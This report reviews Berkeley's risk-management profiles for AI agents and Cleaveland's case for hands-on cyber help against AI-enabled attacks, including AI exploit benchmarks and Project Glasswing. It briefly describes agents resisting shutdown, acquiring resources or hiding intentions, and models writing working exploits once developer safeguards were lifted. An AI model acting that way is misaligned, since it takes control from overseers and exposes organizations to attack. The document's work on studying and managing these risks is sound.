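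Version 1.1 treated agents as one source of risk among many and left fuller guidance for later. *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that NIST's framework doesn't define agents separately, so they come under its general definition of an AI system. In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan R. Murphy and Charlotte Yuan published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. Raman presented it at the launch webinar and Madkour moderated the discussion, according to Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*. PPC Land, a trade news site for online marketing, described the profile's contents in detail in *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

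An AI agent can act on its own answers, set itself smaller goals, change its plan and pass work to other agents, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to decide what to do with its answer. Madkour and her co-authors argue that an agent's risk is therefore more than the sum of the risks of its separate functions. For example, one agent might get a delivery date wrong, a second might order stock to match it, and a third might promise the goods to customers. Testing the second or third agent alone would find nothing wrong. The authors recommend testing agents together and comparing the group's results with those of single agents working on parts of the same task.

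The center's guidance grades AI agents' autonomy from L0 to L5. At L0 the system has no autonomy and a person controls it directly, while at L5 it is fully autonomous and the user only observes. For L4 and L5, the guidance recommends extra safeguards, including emergency shutdown, detailed activity logs and permissions that depend on the agent's role. Organizations can use the scale to add protection gradually as they hand over control.

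According to PPC Land, the profile divides security duties among four groups. Model developers build defenses for planning and tool use. Vendors assess the security of their products and explain the risks of the workflows they sell. Companies that buy agents write safeguards into their contracts and require vendors to disclose the agents' level of autonomy. End users give the agent clear objectives and review its requests for approval.

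End users may have the hardest duty to carry out. People who approve requests all day get tired and start to agree automatically. To reduce this decision fatigue, the guidance recommends monitoring routine actions automatically, sending only unusual or high-stakes ones to a person, and referring the most critical to a senior committee.

The guidance sorts the risks of agents into seven categories. Discrimination can grow through feedback loops, and people with better agents may gain an unfair advantage over others. Agents reduce privacy because they remember more and have access to more accounts. Misinformation spreads when one agent reuses another's mistake, and criminals can automate more of their work. Users may also trust a humanlike agent too much. The longest part covers loss of control, including agents that resist shutdown or acquire resources for themselves.

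Some of the remedies create their own risks. Detailed logs help investigators work out what an agent did, but they also record what people around it did. The authors acknowledge that such logging can amount to continuous surveillance. They advise organizations to log only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypt the logs and limit how long they keep them.

They also acknowledge the guidance's limits. Common rules are difficult to write because researchers define and classify agents in different ways. Methods for measuring risk are immature, especially for long-term harms and for models that hide their intentions. Most existing frameworks were built around single models and may miss risks from an agent's tools, environment and interactions with other agents. Managing agents properly also costs more than managing general-purpose AI, so companies under competitive pressure may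 neglect it. For these reasons, the guidance recommends treating highly capable agents as untrusted, with strict external limits on what they can do.

### Who uses the profiles

Other researchers have cited each profile. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a research agenda for the whole field, based on the views of more than 20 specialists. It cites the 2023 version of the general-purpose profile as an example of an approach that examines how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026) lists the agent profile in its references.

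The July agenda also suggests that the Berkeley agent profile had not met the need for a risk-management framework for agents. The agenda's experts ranked such a framework tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness among possible projects still to be done. They may have voted before the profile came out, however. Gekker and colleagues do not cite the profile, although they do cite 2026 government guidance on agents.

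The ranking is weaker evidence of a gap than it looks. The cost-effectiveness score falls with each existing effort the researchers counted, so it depends on what their search found. One of the authors co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that company's market.

Some businesses recommend the agent profile to their customers. Openlayer's *Agentic AI Risk* (2026) uses it, together with guidance from two US security agencies, as a starting point for classifying risks, and Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk* bases its measurement advice on it. These blog posts show that the profile has reached people who advise companies, but they don't show that any company has changed its practices.

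None of these sources names an AI developer that follows either profile. A developer's use of red teams and staged releases would not prove that the profile influenced it, because Barrett and colleagues based their guidance partly on what DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face were already doing. Barrett's team applied its draft guidance retrospectively to existing models and published the results, but that was the team's own test. Better evidence would be a system card that cited the profile's subcategories, or a developer's account of delaying a release because of them.

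### Voluntary rules and working safeguards

The most obvious objection to voluntary guidance is that no one has to follow it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) lists being voluntary as one reason general AI frameworks may fail to cover agents. Barrett and colleagues reply that their profile is a form of "soft law" that developers have reasons to follow and regulators can draw on when they write binding rules. They also argue that if good practice becomes normal across the industry, careful developers will not lose out to careless ones.

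Voluntary guidance can gain legal force, but only while legislators support it. Colorado's original AI law gave companies a practical reason to follow the NIST framework, which they could use as part of a legal defense, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The argument about competition is weaker because it works only after most developers have joined in. Until then, a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers, which is the pressure that Madkour and her co-authors warn about.

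Making the guidance compulsory would not be enough either. Gekker and colleagues point out that auditors and regulators still lack practical ways to check whether a company follows the existing frameworks. They warn that compliance could become a formality without tests of real results. The written records in the Berkeley profile would help an auditor, but they can be complete even when the tests they describe are poor.

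Another objection is that naming risks is easier than specifying safeguards that work. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a commentary whose author promotes a rival framework, makes this criticism of the agent profile. The criticism is only partly fair to the general-purpose profile, which contains some definite instructions. For example, Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers of the most advanced models increase training compute by no more than three times between rounds of testing.

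Both teams had already conceded part of the point in their profiles. Barrett and colleagues say that best practice is still at an early stage and that they relied partly on their own judgment. Madkour and colleagues say that the field still has to develop many of the evaluations it needs, and that this will be expensive. A company can follow their advice to limit an agent's access and install an emergency shutdown, but it does not yet have reliable tests of whether those safeguards would hold against a highly capable agent.

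## Cleaveland's case for human help against AI-enabled attacks

Ann Cleaveland argues that small organizations will need people, more than software, to protect them from attackers who use AI. She made this case in *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), an article that Tech Policy Press published on 5 June. Her argument has five steps:

1. The most advanced AI models can already turn many known software flaws into working attacks.
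2. The organizations that are least prepared now will suffer most. A food bank, a volunteer fire department or a rural water utility often lacks the money or expertise for a proper security program.
3. Free tools and software will not solve the problem, because these organizations have no time or staff to use them.
4. People whom the organizations trust can get the work done.
5. Government, universities, companies and nonprofits should therefore expand the existing networks of helpers now, whether or not federal AI regulation arrives.

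Cleaveland wants more volunteers, as well as shared hubs that offer ongoing security support at below-market prices. She also wants regional networks that link the volunteers and hubs with government services, and she wants the organizations themselves to know more about security. The hubs could get early access to AI companies' defensive models.

Much of this already exists on a small scale. The Cyber Resilience Corps brings together volunteer programs, including the university clinics and state volunteer teams in Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio. Arizona, Texas and Oregon have regional centers that give free support to public agencies and other community organizations. Cleaveland describes who these programs reach but gives no evidence of how many attacks they prevent. She also chairs the clinics' consortium, a role disclosed in her author note, so she is partly recommending support for her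 own field.

### What the Berkeley benchmark measured

Cleaveland opens with *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can write exploits for 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Chrome-type browsers that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the agent received the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours to use the flaw to run code without permission. To prove success, it had to retrieve a secret string, and another AI system checked that it had used the intended flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times (17 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 120 times (13 percent). An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 15 times.

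Cleaveland reports the two leading scores correctly but leaves out conditions that made the task easier. The researchers had switched off standard defenses, such as placing a program at a random position in memory. When they switched the defenses back on and repeated the successful attempts, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21. The AI companies had also lifted their usual safeguards for the test. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit.

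Other conditions held the scores down. Each agent had one attempt, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. When the researchers allowed Mythos Preview six hours, it kept solving new tasks well beyond the first two. In 69 more cases, it broke in through a different flaw, and those cases did not count.

The benchmark is less informative about attacks on a food bank or a dentist's office, because it included no Windows or phone software and did not test the more common trick of persuading someone to hand over a password. Still, as Anthropic pointed out, software makers had already patched all 898 flaws, so these exploits would work only against people who had not updated, and those are the people Cleaveland is worried about. Wang and colleagues also expect AI to make exploits cheaper and let attackers pursue more targets. Small organizations would then lose some of the protection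 they get from not being worth attacking.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, comes closer to a real break-in. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model had completed it before Mythos Preview. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is a poor guide to attacks on a bank, though a better one to attacks on a volunteer fire department.

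### Project Glasswing and the race to patch

Cleaveland's title is a response to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations Mythos Preview before attackers have a model as good. Anthropic named the program after a butterfly with transparent wings, and a group of butterflies is called a kaleidoscope. The program began on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

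Given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, looks for possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone can use and modify) had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about the low number and criticized the company for withholding details.

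Anthropic gave three explanations. Many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for producing a fix, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. Some of them had asked the company to slow down. This supports Cleaveland's claim that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. But the shortage here is of programmers who maintain the code, and volunteers who help schools and charities cannot replace them.

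Better evidence was available by November, when Mosk had compared the large US firms in the program with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch. Most of the drop was in flaws that attackers were already using when the firm announced them, which suggests defenders were finding some flaws before attackers did.

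This is good news for big software companies and, indirectly, for their customers, but it is weaker evidence about the customers' safety. Anthropic chose the firms, so they may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed, and Mosk could not see whether anyone had installed the patches. The number of exploited flaws did not fall either, and the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because the firms disclosed so many more.

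Attackers were improving as well. By June, Google's threat researchers had seen their first case of an AI system both finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In August, the American Water Works Association, a trade group, asked Congress for more support after attacks on water systems in several states, though it did not blame AI for them (AWWA, 2026). On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It started a program that sends engineers, as well as AI models, to help protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. This moved toward the hands-on help that Cleaveland had asked for in June, though for larger systems than a food bank's.

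### The Canvas attack

Cleaveland's real-world example is the May 2026 attack on Canvas, a system that schools and universities use for assignments, messages and grades. The attackers got in through a flaw in the free version for teachers. Instructure, which owns Canvas, noticed them on 29 April and said on 1 May that it had dealt with the problem. On 7 May, during final exams, the attackers returned through a similar flaw and posted a ransom demand of about $10 million, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Between a Breach and a Hard Place* (2026). The breach affected 8,809 institutions. Instructure took Canvas offline for a time and then made a deal with the attackers, who claimed to have destroyed the stolen data, according to the company's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026).

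The attack shows how many schools can depend on one company, but it does not support every part of Cleaveland's argument. None of these accounts attributes it to AI. The flaws were in Instructure's system, so no school could have patched them, and even a volunteer at every school would not have kept the attackers out.

Volunteers could have helped schools with the work that followed. In its *Technology Security Alert* (2026), Federal Student Aid told institutions to require a second proof of identity at login, close unused accounts, replace the digital keys that connect Canvas to other systems, and check two weeks of activity logs. A small college may have nobody who can do this. Schools also had to decide when it was safe to reconnect, and the Institute for Security and Technology noted that smaller institutions often could not assess the risk themselves.

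The response relied on personal contacts. Michael Klein, a former Education Department adviser now at the institute, called together leaders from more than 20 states, many of whom he already knew. The federal government had suspended or dismantled the councils that used to do this work. Klein's experience is good evidence for Cleaveland's belief in trusted networks. He also pointed out that coordination does not explain why vendors keep making basic mistakes.

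### The study of water utilities

Cleaveland's main evidence for hands-on help is a Cyber Readiness Institute study. She writes that water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security program as those that worked alone. The institute, a nonprofit, ran the pilot from 2023 to 2025 with a Washington think tank and sponsorship from Microsoft. Utilities took a free course on passwords, software updates, suspicious emails and file storage, and wrote a plan for responding to attacks. A coach met regularly with the employee in charge. Of the 72 utilities that began, 43 finished.

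Microsoft's final report, *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, gives completion rates of 76.7 percent with a coach and 23.3 percent without, but these cannot be right. By the report's own count, 12 of the 72 utilities chose to go without a coach, which leaves 60 that had one. A 76.7 percent completion rate among those 60 would mean 46 finished, but only 43 utilities finished in total.

The two percentages add up to 100, which suggests that they are shares of the 43 finishers, 33 with a coach and 10 without. If so, 55 percent of the coached utilities finished (33 of 60), compared with 83 percent of those working alone (10 of 12). Coached utilities would then have been less likely to finish, the opposite of what the report concludes. The mistake seems to come from the report, and Cleaveland repeated it. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Beyond the Tap* makes a larger claim, that the completion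 rate was "over 300% higher" for coached utilities.

Even if the figures were correct, they would not show whether coaching works. Utilities chose whether to have a coach, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Those that declined may have had more expertise, for example. The study also measured whether utilities completed a course, not whether they suffered fewer attacks. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* mentions an earlier pilot with coaches, in which 72 percent of participants finished, and two others without coaches, in which 11 and 41 percent finished. Those results give Cleaveland's case some support, but the pilots may have differed in other ways.

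The final report supports her other claims more firmly. Participants most often named a lack of security staff and a lack of money as reasons they might not act on what they had learned, which fits her view that free materials are not enough. Trust also seems to matter, since calls to more than 1,100 utilities led only a handful to start the course. Over half of those recruited through industry associations finished it, compared with a third of the others.

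### How a cybersecurity clinic works

Cleaveland has described the clinics in more detail than any other part of her plan. *How to Start a Cybersecurity Clinic* (Cleaveland, Bott et al., 2022) explains how a university can set one up. Her coauthors included Gregory Bott and Matthew Hudnall, who taught at the University of Alabama, and Lisa Ho, who directed Berkeley's clinic.

The teachers first spend at least one term deciding which clients to serve and what to offer. They usually rule out risky work, such as trying to break into a client's network or changing its settings. They also check that the students have the right skills and motivation. A class has 15 to 40 students, who work in teams of three to six, and each team has its own client. Each client signs an agreement that sets out what both sides will do.

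Over a semester or two, a team might list the client's computers and sensitive data, assess the main risks, review its password rules and train its staff to recognize fraudulent emails. At Alabama, the client's own technician installs a program that scans the network for flaws, and the students interpret the results. Someone at the client has to take responsibility for each recommendation before the team leaves. Teams are advised against custom code or new security software that the client could not maintain.

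Clinics also have to protect their students. Berkeley's Citizen Clinic works with groups at risk of politically motivated attacks, such as women's reproductive rights organizations. Some clinics give students separate phones and laptops or hide clients' names in class, and occasionally turn away a client because the work would be too dangerous.

Cleaveland and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell whether any of this prevents attacks. Many clinics survey their clients afterwards, but nobody knows how many attacks a client would have suffered without help. To find out, a clinic with a waiting list could choose clients from it at random and later compare their security with that of the applicants it didn't choose.

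### The consortium's growth

Berkeley started the Citizen Clinic in 2018. New America's article on the early days of the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics, *Cybersecurity Clinics Create Online Defense for the Public Good*, reported that the clinic had by then trained more than 100 students and served more than 14 clients. The consortium began in 2021 with five clinics. In 2023, according to Fortune, Google announced more than $20 million for clinics, including $10 million to open new ones at places such as community colleges and historically Black colleges. The Strauss Center's *Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics Welcomes 15 New Clinics* reported that the total later grew to more than $25 million, with the aim of developing 25 US clinics by 2025. The consortium wants a clinic in every US state by 2030.

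The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics had 56 clinics at the end of 2025, 51 percent more than a year earlier, according to Claremont Graduate University's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026). By July 2026 it had 60 clinics in eight countries, including 44 across 29 US states, and they had trained more than 3,700 students, according to Dakota State University's *DSU celebrates five years of the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics* (2026). The clinics have served more than 900 organizations, according to the Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026). These figures show steady growth and a contribution to training, but they do not measure how much safer the clients became.

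The clinics are far from meeting the need. Cleaveland writes of "millions" of organizations that cannot protect themselves. Indiana University's clinic helps about 20 clients a year and has a waiting list, according to ABC57's *How IU's Cybersecurity Clinic is addressing 'cyber hygiene' while training students*. If all 60 clinics worked at that rate, they would serve about 1,200 clients a year and would need about 130 years to help each of the 156,000 public water systems in the United States once.

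### Can volunteers keep up?

Automated attacks can come at any hour, while a student team may take a whole semester to assess one client. If AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, helpers who visit occasionally will be too slow to stop the attack.

Cleaveland's writing supports two replies. The first is that most of what clinics do is preparation, which does not depend on speed. Requiring a second proof of identity at login protects an organization even if the attacker's software is very fast. Anthropic similarly recommends basic controls because they help without "any single patch landing in time". The second reply is that Cleaveland's plan leaves continuing protection to the shared hubs, which could run AI defenses for many organizations at once. This is a good answer in principle, and it makes the hubs more important than the volunteers for stopping attacks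 in progress. Her article does not estimate what the hubs would cost.

Better software could also do more good than visits. When Instructure fixes a flaw in Canvas, it protects thousands of schools at once, with no work on their part. Mosk's results suggest that AI is already helping large companies find such flaws before attackers do. Cleaveland replies that small organizations postpone updates and have no time to set up AI defenses of their own. That is true of software they run themselves, such as a water plant's control system, but much less so of online services, which the vendor updates. The Canvas attack suggests that her plan should include measures to make vendors write safer software or install updates automatically, but it has none.

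The two approaches compete for money more than they conflict. No study that Cleaveland cites compares what a dollar achieves when spent on coaches, shared hubs or safer software. Her plan could go ahead without federal AI regulation, but it would probably need public money. The "circuit riders" she wants to copy, experts who travel between rural water systems, come from a tradition of federally funded help. In its report on the water pilot, Microsoft criticized the federal government for cutting funds to groups that provide this kind of help.

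### What has changed in her argument

Cleaveland recommended hands-on help well before she connected it to AI. In the early New America article, she said the clinic's clients often could not defend themselves against cyberattacks, surveillance, online harassment and disinformation. The 2022 article does not mention AI. It presents clinics as a way to train students and protect organizations that cannot afford consultants, and expresses hope for clinics in every state.

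By June 2026 Cleaveland was proposing much the same remedy, but AI had made it more urgent. Her examples had shifted from activist groups toward schools, dentists and water utilities, and she was asking for permanent services as well as university courses. Others at her center hold similar views. Sarah Powazek, who directs its public-interest cybersecurity program, discussed the need to protect hospitals, schools and local governments on an episode of the Cybersecurity Defenders Podcast, *Roadmap to Community Cyber Defense with Sarah Powazek*.

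The article about a humanoid robot, listed without a date on her World Economic Forum author page, deals with a different problem. Its Chinese title is about how to fit a safety lock once AI has a body. Small organizations usually need help with well-known precautions they have not taken, but a student team would be unlikely to succeed with the robot where Capgemini's specialists had failed. Buyers of such robots would therefore need the manufacturer to let them inspect the software.
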